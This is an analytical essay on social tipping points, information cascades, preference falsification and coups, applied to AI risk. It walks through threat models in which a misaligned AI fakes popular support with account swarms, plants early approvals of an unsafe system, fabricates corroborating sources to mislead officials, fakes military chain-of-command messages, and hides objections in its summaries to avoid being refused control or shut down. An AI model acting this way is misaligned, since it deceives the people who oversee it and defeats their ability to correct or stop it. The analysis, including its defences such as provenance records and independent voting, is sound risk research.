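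A swarm could tip a convention only if fabricated people counted towards the critical mass. Centola's experiment is good evidence that they can. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* describes the experiment's confederates as computer bots, and Centola and colleagues report that players had no way to distinguish them from other participants. The confederates had their full effect because the other players took them for ordinary participants.

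The committed minorities also made up a quarter or more of the group. The relevant quantity is the minority's share of a person's encounters, which can differ greatly from its share of all accounts. Small communities are much more exposed than nations. If 100 fabricated members joined an online community of 300 equally active people, they would make up a quarter of it. To reach the same share among all American adults, a swarm would need about 87 million accounts as active as real people, and it would still be absent from conversations at home and at work.

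How much a fabricated person counts also depends on the behaviour. If a convention consists only of what people write online, a fake account can follow it as well as anyone. But it cannot vote, strike or refuse an order; it can only make real people expect that others will. In the crowd at the start of this section, fabricated participants could start the chain if everyone believed in them and nobody could see who had really come. In a public square, people would soon notice they were missing. Expecting a higher turnout can even keep people at home, as it did among the Hong Kong students.

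### What detection and identity checks would change

A tipping point also makes the value of detection depend on the size of the swarm. Suppose an online community has 1,000 real members, all accounts are equally active and the critical mass is 25%. A swarm of 400 accounts makes up 28.6% of the community, and removing 80 of them reduces its share to 24.2%, just below the critical mass. If the swarm has 1,000 accounts, removing half still leaves it with a third of the community, and moderators would have to remove about 667 to get below 25%. Detection software that removes half of a swarm's accounts could therefore prevent the change in the first case but make no difference in the second.

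The swarm can also replace the accounts it loses. Schroeder and colleagues expect a continuing arms race, in which detectors look for statistically unusual coordination and swarms learn to imitate genuine grassroots activity. Because they do not expect detection to stop every swarm, they see its purpose as raising the attacker's costs. Each real person whom a platform wrongly removes also increases the swarm's share of the remaining accounts.

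Identity checks would address the premise more directly. If each account required a different verified person, the size of a swarm would depend on how many identities its operator could obtain, and cheap computing would no longer be enough. But real people could pass the checks and then lend their accounts or post what an AI wrote for them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* considers this mix of human credibility and AI scale the most plausible near-term threat.

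The timing of removing or exposing a swarm matters, because once real people have adopted a convention, they can sustain it without the accounts that started it. Flint and colleagues found that committed agents could often leave an AI population partway through a change without stopping it. Removing a swarm at that stage may therefore change nothing. Exposing it can also do harm, because people who learn that many voices were fake may stop believing the real ones. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators would welcome that result.

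## Information cascades

Players in Centola's experiment copied one another because they earned money for matching. People also copy without such a reward, because others may know something they don't. If an agency sees that two others have approved an AI system, it may reasonably suppose that their tests went well and approve the system even though its own test went badly. Economists call it an information cascade when people set aside their own evidence because they infer more from what others did. Two 1992 studies independently showed how a few early choices can lead everyone who follows to make the wrong choice.

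### The first three choosers

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, assume that people choose one after another between two options, such as approving or rejecting a system. The same option is right for everyone, and at the start both are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private signal, evidence that nobody else sees, which points to the right option with a probability p greater than one half. Everyone also sees the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. People care only about choosing correctly, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

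Suppose the choosers are agencies testing an AI system that is unsafe, and each agency's test is right 70% of the time. The first agency has only its own test result and follows it. The second can infer that result from the first agency's choice. If its own result is the same, it makes the same choice. If the results differ, they cancel out and it tosses a coin.

If both agencies approve, the third knows that the first test was favourable and that the second probably was too, because the second agency would have approved only half the time after an unfavourable result. The two approvals outweigh one unfavourable test, so the third agency approves whatever its own test showed. The fourth learns nothing from that approval and is in the same position as the third, as is every later agency. If the first two agencies had disagreed, their choices would have cancelled out and the third would have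 been in the same position as the first.

The long-run chance of a wrong cascade follows from these steps. For the first two agencies both to choose wrongly, the first signal must be wrong, which has probability 1 − p. The second must also be wrong, or be right and lose the coin toss, which has probability (1 − p) + p/2. Multiplying the two gives (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. The sequence starts afresh with probability p(1 − p), and dividing by the probability that it does not gives

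chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

| Accuracy of each signal | Chance of error when choosing alone | Chance of a wrong cascade |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Seeing other agencies' decisions helps an agency choose correctly, but only a little. If the agencies also published their test results, evidence would keep accumulating and later agencies would almost certainly choose correctly. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the research that followed, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that people who see only others' choices gain less than half of the improvement possible over deciding alone, however accurate their signals are.

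In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives a starker example, in which a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them have signals that favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels out the first's, which leaves only the slight initial preference for A, so she chooses A too. Everyone after her does the same. If she had followed her own signal, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm that her reasonable choice does to the others a herd externality.

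Cascades of this kind occur only when people can see others choose among a few distinct options. When people can choose any amount, such as how much to donate, their choices usually reflect small differences in their evidence, so later people can keep learning from them. A secret ballot hides people's choices, although polls and early primaries reveal some of them. In the 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that John Kerry's early primary victories in 2004 helped him win later ones.

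### Persuading the first choosers

An AI system that wanted the agencies to approve the unsafe system would need to persuade only the first two, as long as nobody else knew it had done so. Without interference, the chance of a cascade of approvals is 25%. If the AI persuades only the first agency, the second approves with probability 65%, either because its own test is wrong (30%) or because it tosses a coin and approves (35%). If the second agency rejects the system, the sequence starts again with the usual 25% risk, so the total chance of a wrong cascade is 74%. If the AI persuades the first two agencies, the chance is 100%, and persuading more agencies has no further effect.

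An analyst who assumed that harm is proportional to the number of agencies persuaded would estimate that persuading two out of 1,000 does 0.2% as much harm as persuading all of them, which is too low by a factor of 500. However, the chance of a wrong cascade does rise linearly with the strength of persuasion. Raising the first agency's chance of a wrong choice from 30% to 40% adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of a wrong cascade, and raising it from 40% to 50% adds another 7. The same effect on an agency that chooses late changes nothing, because it would have followed the others anyway.

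In the model, if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else follows, even if that person's signal is only slightly more accurate than theirs. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to change a community's behaviour should concentrate on its early leaders, though they concede that one person rarely has that much influence in reality. The tactic is much older than AI. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* describes claques, people hired to applaud or heckle in theatres, and shill bidders, who place fake bids at auctions to raise the price.

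### How a cascade breaks

If each agency's own test is 70% accurate, two approvals justify 75% confidence that approval is right. After a thousand approvals, confidence should still be 75%, because the last 998 added no information. If an equally accurate public test then finds the system unsafe, confidence falls to 57%. An agency whose own test is also unfavourable would reject the system, so decisions depend on the agencies' own tests again and the cascade ends. An unfavourable result from a public test that was 88% accurate would immediately start a cascade of rejections.

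This fragility separates information cascades from the strikes and conventions discussed earlier, where each additional participant makes it safer or more rewarding to join. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private signals are 75% accurate and there is no public evidence, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81%. It rises to 86% with an average of one public signal along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten.

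They also describe 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village who were offered a hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as the old one. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided that the maize tasted worse. The villagers could judge the results for themselves as well as watch their neighbours, whereas people deciding whether an AI system will remain safe cannot observe the outcome in advance.

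Public evidence can also make a group less accurate if it comes too early. If everyone first sees a public signal slightly more accurate than their own, they all follow it, and their choices reflect none of their own evidence. With signals that are 70% accurate, the group is wrong about 30% of the time, compared with about 25% without the public signal.

Suspicion also protects people to some extent. Suppose everyone believes that each early chooser might be a plant who approves regardless of the evidence. In the example with 70% accuracy, two approvals still outweigh an unfavourable test if people put the chance that each chooser is a plant below about 31%. If they put it at 40%, a cascade takes three approvals in a row. A rejection keeps its full weight, because no plant would have made it. But later agencies discount honest approvals along with planted ones, so suspicion also makes it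 harder to get a safe system accepted.

### Do people reason this way?

Anderson and Holt tested the model in 1997 with two urns. One contained two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other contained the reverse. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private from an urn that the experimenters had picked at random, then announced which urn they thought it was. Each ball therefore signalled the correct urn two times out of three. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 rounds, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

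That result shows that people sometimes follow others against their own evidence, but not that they do so for the reasons in the model. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested this in an experiment and found little sign of the reasoning that the model assumes. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the rule and the model predict the same choice whenever a person's signal agrees with the earlier choices. Only cases where the two predictions differ can show which one describes how people decide.

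If people rely on their own evidence more than the model assumes, two planted choices will often fail to start a cascade, and the group will learn more from each choice. In one variant of the model, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that an overconfident second chooser, who never tosses a coin, makes everyone from the third onwards more accurate. Experience may also help. In experiments by Alevy, Haigh and List, cited in the 2021 survey, professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade still followed other people's incorrect choices against their own signals, but they fell into wrong cascades less often than students did.

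### Songs and comments

Larger experiments have tested whether early choices also influence people who differ in taste. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults recruited online, could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

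The eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became popular in each. In every world, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than they were among people who chose independently. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still mattered, since the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

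Salganik and colleagues call this similar to information cascades but not identical, because listeners had many options, could hear a song before deciding, and had no single right answer that suited everyone. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and found that the download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. An AI system that used false popularity of this kind to spread a claim would therefore gain attention more easily than agreement. It would do most harm where people act without examining what they are choosing.

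*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers created false popularity by reversing the ranking of the songs. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the ranking as a whole did not stay reversed.

On a site resembling Reddit, Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave some of more than 100,000 new comments a single false positive vote and others a single false negative one. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, comments with a false positive vote went on to attract more positive votes than untouched comments. Comments with a false negative vote attracted more negative votes but even more positive ones, so their final scores were no lower than those of untouched comments. Muchnik and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to a general preference for positive ratings, combined with an increase in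 the number of people voting after either kind of false vote. The effect of a false positive vote may thus last longer than that of a false negative one, at least where voting takes no effort and little depends on it.

### Six sources, one AI

People who consult the same AI system can all make the same mistake without copying one another. If six advisers each ask the same assistant and pass on its answer, the person they advise hears six opinions but has only one piece of evidence. This can happen even if no one planted the mistake and all the advisers are honest.

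A common source is dangerous when people don't know about it. Suppose a minister starts undecided and hears the same claim from six sources, each right 70% of the time. If the sources were independent, she could be 99.4% confident in the claim. If all six had repeated one AI's answer, she should be only 70% confident. A contradicting seventh source of the same quality would lower her confidence only to 98.6% if she mistakenly thought the six were independent, but would return her to 50% if she knew where their answer came from. An ordinary information cascade is fragile because people know how little evidence supports it, which they don't know when the common source is hidden.

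*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from early 2026, describes a takeover risk that depends on this kind of hidden source. It concerns AI systems that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, and assumes they are misaligned and trying to convince officials of particular falsehoods. In its main example, an AI tries to make a politician distrust a longtime adviser. The chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent. The AI fabricates a think tank report that describes his advice as misguided, and the politician receives angry constituent emails, some of which are synthetic. When the politician asks for the case in the adviser's favour, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find. By the end, six other sources seem to confirm the claim, but all of them trace back in some way to the same AI.

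The claim is limited to beliefs slightly outside what people would normally accept, and does not extend to convincing anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. The politician believes the AI because it has been right before, so it does not have to argue brilliantly. For example, it warned of problems in an infrastructure bill, and those problems cost the state $40 million after the politician ignored the warning. The persuasion experiments did not test this kind of trust, because the AI in them had no record of being right.

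### How far officials would rely on it

The essay supports its premise about reliance mainly with evidence of adoption. In January 2026, for example, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and that leading models would soon be on all its classified and unclassified networks. But officials who use an AI to summarise a bill may still reject its advice about whom to trust.

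A reader's comment on the essay gives a more direct example of misplaced trust. British police banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match, partly because of an earlier visit by the team, which an AI had invented. The police should have checked the claim before acting on it, but the error came to light and the local police chief resigned. A false claim about a football fixture is much easier to check than one about an adviser's loyalty.

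Another commenter objects that officials already depend on technical advisers who exaggerate threats in their own fields or have political biases. The commenter argues that these advisers have influence but have not destroyed democracies, and that officials can hear from others who disagree. The essay's author replies that a human adviser can rarely influence many other decision-makers at once or control what they read, while an AI that summarises documents and conversations could do both. This is the important difference, but it exists only if the same AI serves most of the people around the official. If departments use different systems and still read original documents, the AI is more like a biased adviser.

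The commenter eventually accepts that officials would be tempted to defer to systems this capable, but regards this as a problem of deference rather than persuasion. To estimate this risk, an assessor would need to measure how often officials act on an AI's advice without checking it, because a test of how well the AI argues would miss the danger.

### Whether rival systems would expose the lie

A politician who also consulted a competing AI might learn that the first had lied. The essay accepts that this could help but says the second AI might not want to expose the first, or be able to. Even if it did, the politician might fail to decide between them, side with whichever AI they prefer, or dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary error. The essay also predicts that people who distrust their AI will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust theirs. It offers no direct evidence for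 these predictions, which concern systems more capable than any that researchers could have tested.

Rival systems can also make the same error when they share a source. In the 2026 midterms, as described above, chatbots began citing fake candidate websites within 48 hours. Two assistants that draw on the same planted page are no more independent than two copies of one assistant, so a politician who asked both would be falsely reassured when they agreed.

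However, a rival may have an easier task than the essay suggests, because it doesn't have to prove that the adviser is loyal. In the minister's case above, showing that the six sources were really one would cut her justified confidence from 99.4% to 70% before anyone had examined the claim itself. Investigators could often establish this from records of which system had drafted a report or summarised a meeting, if someone kept those records and the AI could not alter them.

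Institutions can also protect their members' independent judgement. Banerjee shows that people might all agree in advance to stop the first few choosers from seeing one another's choices. Some courts similarly have their most junior judges vote first. Bikhchandani and colleagues trace the practice to the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, and report that US Navy courts still use it.

If 11 officials, each right 70% of the time, record their judgements separately, their majority will be wrong about 8% of the time, compared with 25% for a cascade. Two planted votes for the wrong option would raise the risk to 27%, whereas two plants at the start of a sequence would make a wrong cascade certain. For separate voting to offer this protection, the officials have to write down their views before they consult the AI. If all 11 ask the same assistant first and repeat its answer, the majority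 will be wrong whenever the assistant is.

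## Preference falsification

Preference falsification, as the economist Timur Kuran calls it, means publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. An official might approve an AI system she thinks is dangerous because everyone senior to her seems to favour it and objecting could damage her career. In an information cascade, by contrast, she would approve it because earlier approvals had convinced her that it was safe. If most of her office falsifies its preferences in this way, a majority opposes the system without any of them knowing it. Giving them more arguments against the system might then change nothing, but letting them learn of one another's opposition could reverse the decision.

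### The cost of keeping quiet

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models a society in which a government and an opposition compete for open support. Each person picks the public position y that gives the highest value of

V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

Here x is the person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, on a scale from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's. R is the reputational value of a public position. It rises with the share of people openly on the same side, because they offer one another company and support. N is the value of honesty, which is highest when x and y are equal and falls as the person's public position y moves away from x. The person ignores the benefits of a new government, because one individual's choice would not bring one about.

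When people expect the opposition to grow, the reputational advantage of backing the government shrinks. Each person speaks out once that advantage no longer makes up for the discomfort of lying. This point is their threshold, and those who dislike the government most reach it first. The model also explains why the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him together in 1978 and 1979. Some held out at great personal risk even after his fall, and Kuran argues that these were the people who most preferred the Shah and so found it hardest to pretend otherwise.

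People do not count equally in the model. A lieutenant stationed in the capital has more weight than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential share of the population can carry out a revolution.

### A society of ten

In *Now out of Never*, his 1991 paper on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran illustrates the theory with a society of ten people. The table shows their thresholds, as percentages of the whole group, before and after the second person comes to dislike the government slightly more.

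| Society | Thresholds (%) | Openly opposed |
|---|---|---:|
| A, before | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| A, after | 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| B, before | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| B, after | 0, **10**, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

The chain works as it did in Granovetter's crowd. In society A, it continues until only the last person still supports the government. In society B, it stops after one more dissident, because nobody else will join when only 20% oppose the government.

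Kuran adds to Granovetter's model a reason why nobody can see the thresholds. Before the change, an observer in either society would find nine out of ten people professing loyalty. Even if the second person's threshold had fallen from 60 to 20 over the previous decade, the observer would have seen no public sign of it.

In Kuran's 1989 model, nobody is willing to dissent alone. In one example, 20% of the people come to agree completely with the opposition but still say nothing, because each expects to be alone. Kuran concludes that a shift in private preferences can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself. That conclusion depends on everyone being afraid to go first, since in society A a private change of mind was enough to start one.

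A jump in the opposition's expected support can start a revolution even if no one's private preferences change. Kuran compares three societies that all begin with no open opposition, so a poll of what people say in public would give the same result in each. In the first, everyone joins the opposition if people come to expect that more than 20% will. In the second, they have to expect more than 50%, and support then settles at 80%. In the third, no change in expectations is enough to start a revolution. Kuran measures a society's revolutionary potential as the size of the possible shift minus the jump in expectations needed to start it, which gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.

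### Surprising beforehand, obvious afterwards

In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled Iran, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Kuran reports that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. These people had excellent sources and strong reasons to get the answer right, but they needed to know the private thoughts of people who had good reasons to hide them. Most politically important Iranians had rushed to join the Shah's new party four years before the revolution, and many later said they had resented it.

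After a revolution, people who hid their grievances can describe them, and people who were content have a reason to claim that they had always been opposed. Historians therefore find plenty of evidence of discontent. Kuran argues that two mental shortcuts then mislead them: they notice the facts that fit the outcome, and they expect a great event to have a great cause. Writers who trace the Russian Revolution of 1917 to a rising tide of strikes tend to overlook that the preceding decade had far fewer strikes than the one before it. Those who blame Iran's revolution on economic disappointment rarely ask why there was no revolution in Turkey, Brazil or India, which also suffered in the 1970s.

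The revolutions of 1989 produced a similar abundance of explanations. According to The New York Review of Books, Poles and Catholics like to credit the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians credit the Hungarian reformers who let East Germans escape through the Iron Curtain. But few East Germans said they had expected the revolution. Kuran's 1991 paper cites a survey from early 1990 in which the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Hindsight inflates the number who say yes, so the true share who expected it was probably even lower.

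An analyst who studies past upheavals to learn the warning signs will find those signs clearer than they were at the time. Anyone who expects opinion surveys to show that an AI system has pushed a society close to a tipping point is likely to overestimate how clear such signs are in advance.

### Leipzig in 1989

East Germany's best-known protests took place in Leipzig on Monday evenings, after prayers for peace at a city church. Several thousand people marched in late September 1989. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, although the government had assembled armed forces in the city. The forces did not fire. By early November hundreds of thousands were marching, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened.

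The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argued in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) that each of these marches gave the public evidence of how many people were unhappy with the regime. The evidence depended on how turnout compared with what people had expected. If 5,000 committed activists would march whatever happened, a crowd of 5,000 reveals nothing new, but a crowd of 20,000 reveals 15,000 other unhappy people. Ordinary citizens with something to lose were also better evidence of general discontent than known radicals.

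In Kuran's model, a larger crowd makes it less risky for people to express an opinion they already hold. In Lohmann's, people also learn from the crowd how bad the regime is, so their opinions can change. Her model can explain why demonstrations shrink as well as grow, as they did in Leipzig over five waves between 1989 and 1991, because people have less reason to march once they have learned what they can from earlier marches. Both models fit the growth of the crowds in October 1989, so we can't tell from that growth how much of the change came from people forming new opinions rather than expressing ones they already held.

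The crowds grew partly because people learned about one another's views, but also because circumstances changed. Hungary had opened its border, the Soviet Union had signalled that it would not intervene, and the decision not to shoot on 9 October made later marches safer. A false rumour could have led East Germans to expect a larger crowd, but it could not have removed the threat of Soviet intervention.

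### Moving beliefs about other people

Kuran gives the leader of an opposition three tasks: convincing people that others secretly want change, changing what people themselves want, and making it more rewarding to side with the opposition. Khomeini worked on all three. He organised strikes and marches to make the opposition look overwhelming, and spread the message that the Shah's soldiers sympathised with the crowds. An AI system could attempt the same tasks, but the persuasion experiments described earlier mostly measure how well AI changes what people want.

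Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, models insurgents who use violence to shape citizens' expectations. All citizens see the attacks and use them to judge how widespread anti-government feeling is before deciding whether to rise up. Bueno de Mesquita deliberately rules out the possibility that the violence merely gives everyone a signal to act together, so it can affect turnout only by changing what citizens believe about how others feel.

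Field evidence shows that correcting such beliefs can change behaviour. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure. They then offered all the men a choice between an online gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. The information raised the share who chose the service from 23% to 32%.

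Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the control group. The share who had been to an interview rose from 1% to 6%. Employment rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The treatment did not argue for women's employment, which most of the men already supported. A study that measured only the men's own support would probably have found almost no effect.

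The same mechanism can release views that a society had discouraged. Two weeks before the 2016 American election, Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin recruited people in states that Donald Trump was almost certain to win, and asked each person to authorise a small donation to an anti-immigration organisation. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020) reports that 54% agreed when the choice was anonymous, but only 34% did when they thought a researcher might contact them to discuss it. This gap disappeared among people the researchers had first told that Trump would almost certainly win their state. After the election, there was no gap even among people who had not been told this.

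Anonymous donations did not rise, which suggests that the news made people more willing to show hostility to immigrants without making them more hostile. However, the public setting involved only a possible conversation with a stranger, so it may be a poor guide to what people would say in front of neighbours or employers.

In both experiments the researchers told the truth. An AI system could often do the same by selecting facts about what other people think, which would leave fact-checkers with nothing to correct. It could also lie about opinions that people keep private, and such a lie would be hard to disprove.

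To detect such effects, persuasion researchers would have to ask participants before and after the conversation what they think others believe and would do. Suppose an AI leaves an engineer's opposition to a dangerous order at 80 out of 100, but lowers her estimate of how many colleagues would refuse it from 40% to 10%. The usual measure, change in her own opinion, would show no effect. But if her threshold for refusing is 25% of colleagues, she will now obey. Researchers would also need to test the direction of such effects, since the Hong Kong students became less likely to march when they learned that more of their peers would.

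### Bots and the spiral of silence

People who feel outnumbered often fall silent, which makes their side look smaller and silences others who agree with them. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann named this process the spiral of silence in the 1970s. *Are social bots a real threat?* (Björn Ross and colleagues, 2019) simulated it on a social network with bots, automated accounts that always voiced one opinion. The simulated people kept the same opinions throughout and decided whether to voice them based on what they heard from their contacts.

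In a simulated, highly polarised network, bots that made up 2% to 4% of the accounts could be enough for their side to dominate the discussion in two out of three cases. The result depended on how densely connected the network was and where in it the bots were. Two equal camps should each dominate about half the time without any bots, so the gain is only roughly 17 percentage points. Ross and colleagues give no evidence that real users fall silent as readily as the simulated ones.

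The required share in Ross's simulation is far below the 25% in Centola's experiment, but Centola's players had to adopt a new convention, while Ross's simulated people only had to stop talking. Silencing opponents may well be easier than converting them, and an AI swarm that silenced people without changing their minds would not affect the results of an anonymous opinion poll.

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, describes a popular account of the Arab uprisings of 2011, in which social media endangered regimes that depended on scarce information and preference falsification, because it let people discover what others thought. This account assumes that real people write the messages online. If many messages could be fabricated, readers may learn less about their fellow citizens from a larger number of them.

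### Coups as coordination games

Falsified preferences and mistaken expectations can matter most in a small group with great power. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do. Officers may have political views, but they care most about being on the winning side and avoiding a war within the army. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, which Singh says is why they so often rush to seize the radio station. Like the Rwandan broadcasts, an announcement that the army has taken power is public, so each officer knows that the others have heard it.

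Suppose that joining a successful coup leaves an officer one unit better off than staying loyal, and joining a failed one leaves him three units worse off. He will join if he thinks the chance of success, q, satisfies

q > 3(1 − q), or q > 75%

If every commander puts the coup's chance of success at 70%, all of them stay loyal and it fails. If a broadcast raises their estimate to 80%, all of them join and it succeeds. Their opinion of the plotters is the same in both cases. An estimate of the broadcast's effect that is proportional to the number of commanders it converted to the plotters' cause would be zero.

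The plotters of the Soviet coup of August 1991 lost this contest. They had tanks in Moscow, but their leader's hands shook at a televised press conference, and the evening news showed the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, standing on a tank and defying them. Officers who saw this had good reason to doubt that the coup would succeed.

An AI system that handled the messages and briefings of a few dozen commanders could in principle tell each one that the others had already accepted a new chain of command. This would take no skill at political argument. But private messages lack the publicity of a broadcast, and a commander could expose the lie by calling a trusted colleague over a separate line. Singh's evidence, including interviews with people involved in Ghana's coups, is about human plotters who commanded soldiers. The AI would also need somebody to give the first order, or enough control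 over communications to fake one.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Because nobody observes private preferences directly, a defender of the theory can explain any sudden revolution by saying that people had been hiding their discontent. If no revolution comes, the defender can say that perhaps they were not hiding enough. Macy and Evtushenko list the events to which researchers have applied threshold models and related ideas, including the fall of the Soviet Union, crime sprees, failed share offerings and the booing of speakers. Explaining many events after they happen does not test a theory.

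Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, replied that his claim is open to refutation. He predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise people, and a theory that accurately forecast their timing would prove him wrong. This is a fair test of whether revolutions are predictable. It is a much weaker test of whether preference falsification makes them unpredictable, because they could be unpredictable for other reasons, such as a ruler's illness or an officer's decision not to shoot.

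Writing the theory as a computer program also makes it more testable, because the program has to specify exactly what each person can see and when they act. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) simulates Kuran's model to examine which conditions make a political cascade more or less likely.

Researchers can get more direct evidence by measuring private preferences before anything happens. In a list experiment, they give half the participants a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". Participants report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what any individual thinks of the president. If the average is 1.9 with the short list and 2.4 with the long one, about 50% agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can compare this with the share who agree when asked directly.

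The results vary greatly between countries. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Timothy Frye and colleagues, 2017) estimated that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin in early 2015, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions. In an online survey in China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 points. The method can therefore produce evidence against the suspicion that a popular ruler is secretly hated, as it largely did in Russia.

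List experiments, however, are too imprecise to locate a tipping point. With 2,000 participants, a typical one has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a direct question. They also measure how many people hold an opinion, but the outcome in Kuran's society of ten depended on how many others each person needed to see speak out before doing so themselves. Even a perfect list experiment might not have distinguished society A from society B.

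### How much hidden opposition it takes

A persuader cannot reveal discontent that does not exist. Kuran accepts this and says that many generations of talented revolutionaries may come and go before a society is ready for a major change. If Frye and colleagues are right, a great many Russians really did support Putin in 2015, so an AI system that told Russians then that nearly everyone secretly opposed him would have been wrong.

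The hidden opposition does not have to be a majority. In Kuran's model, a cascade requires an unbroken series of thresholds from the first dissidents upwards. People near the top of the series may privately prefer the old regime but join the revolution because defending the old regime has become dangerous.

The need for hidden opposition limits an AI system trying to start an uprising more than one trying to prevent resistance. Suppose most officials in a ministry would refuse to hand control of a weapons system to an AI if they thought their colleagues would refuse too. Preference falsification would already hide much of their opposition, so the AI could prevent a refusal without changing their minds. It would only have to keep them from learning how many of them agree, for instance by leaving objections out of the summaries it writes.

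### Where a cascade ends

Starting a cascade also doesn't guarantee control over its result. The crowds that brought down the Shah included Westernised intellectuals, communists, industrialists, and veiled and unveiled women, and many did not want the theocracy that followed. Khomeini's government then executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had marched against the Shah. Kuran argues that new rulers carry out such purges because they have just seen how quickly apparent support can vanish and fear a second cascade.

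A piece on History News Network argues that revolutions produced by a tipping point alone, without a long-term breakdown of the state, achieve moderate success at best and often end in civil war or failure. People may consider this risk before they speak. *Never out of Now* analyses surveys from before and after the Arab Spring and finds that criticism of the regime fell in some authoritarian countries. It attributes the fall to people who feared that something worse would replace the regime, and who were discouraged from criticising it when the uprisings made revolution look more likely to succeed.

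Besides setting off a cascade, an AI system that needed a particular group in power would therefore need allies organised well enough to take control afterwards, as Khomeini's were. Uncertainty about who would end up in power would matter less to a system that needed only a few days of confusion about who had the authority to shut it down.

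## How often cascades happen and what stops them

The cascades in Iran and East Germany are famous because they succeeded. Many attempts stop after reaching a few people, and hardly anyone records them, so the famous cases make cascades look easier to start than they are. A risk estimate needs a base rate, the share of all attempts that spread widely. It also has to allow for damping, any process that shrinks or reverses a shift in opinion or behaviour after it starts.

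### Most of what people share goes nowhere

Online platforms provide the best counts of cascades because they record failures as well as successes. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), Goel, Watts and Goldstein examined seven products and kinds of content. They defined a seed as someone who adopted something without being led to it by an earlier adopter, and a cascade as one seed plus everyone who followed, directly or through others.

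| What people adopted | Cascades with only a seed | Average cascade size | Adoptions by seeds or one step away |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yahoo! charity campaign | 89% | 1.2 | 99% |
| Tool for watching videos together | 73% | 1.4 | 96% |
| Online puzzle game | 94% | 1.2 | 97% |
| News stories on Twitter | 95% | 1.2 | 98% |
| Videos on Twitter | 96% | 1.1 | 96% |
| Facebook app about friends' politics | 84% | 1.4 | 94% |
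| Paid internet phone calls | 92% | 1.2 | 94% |

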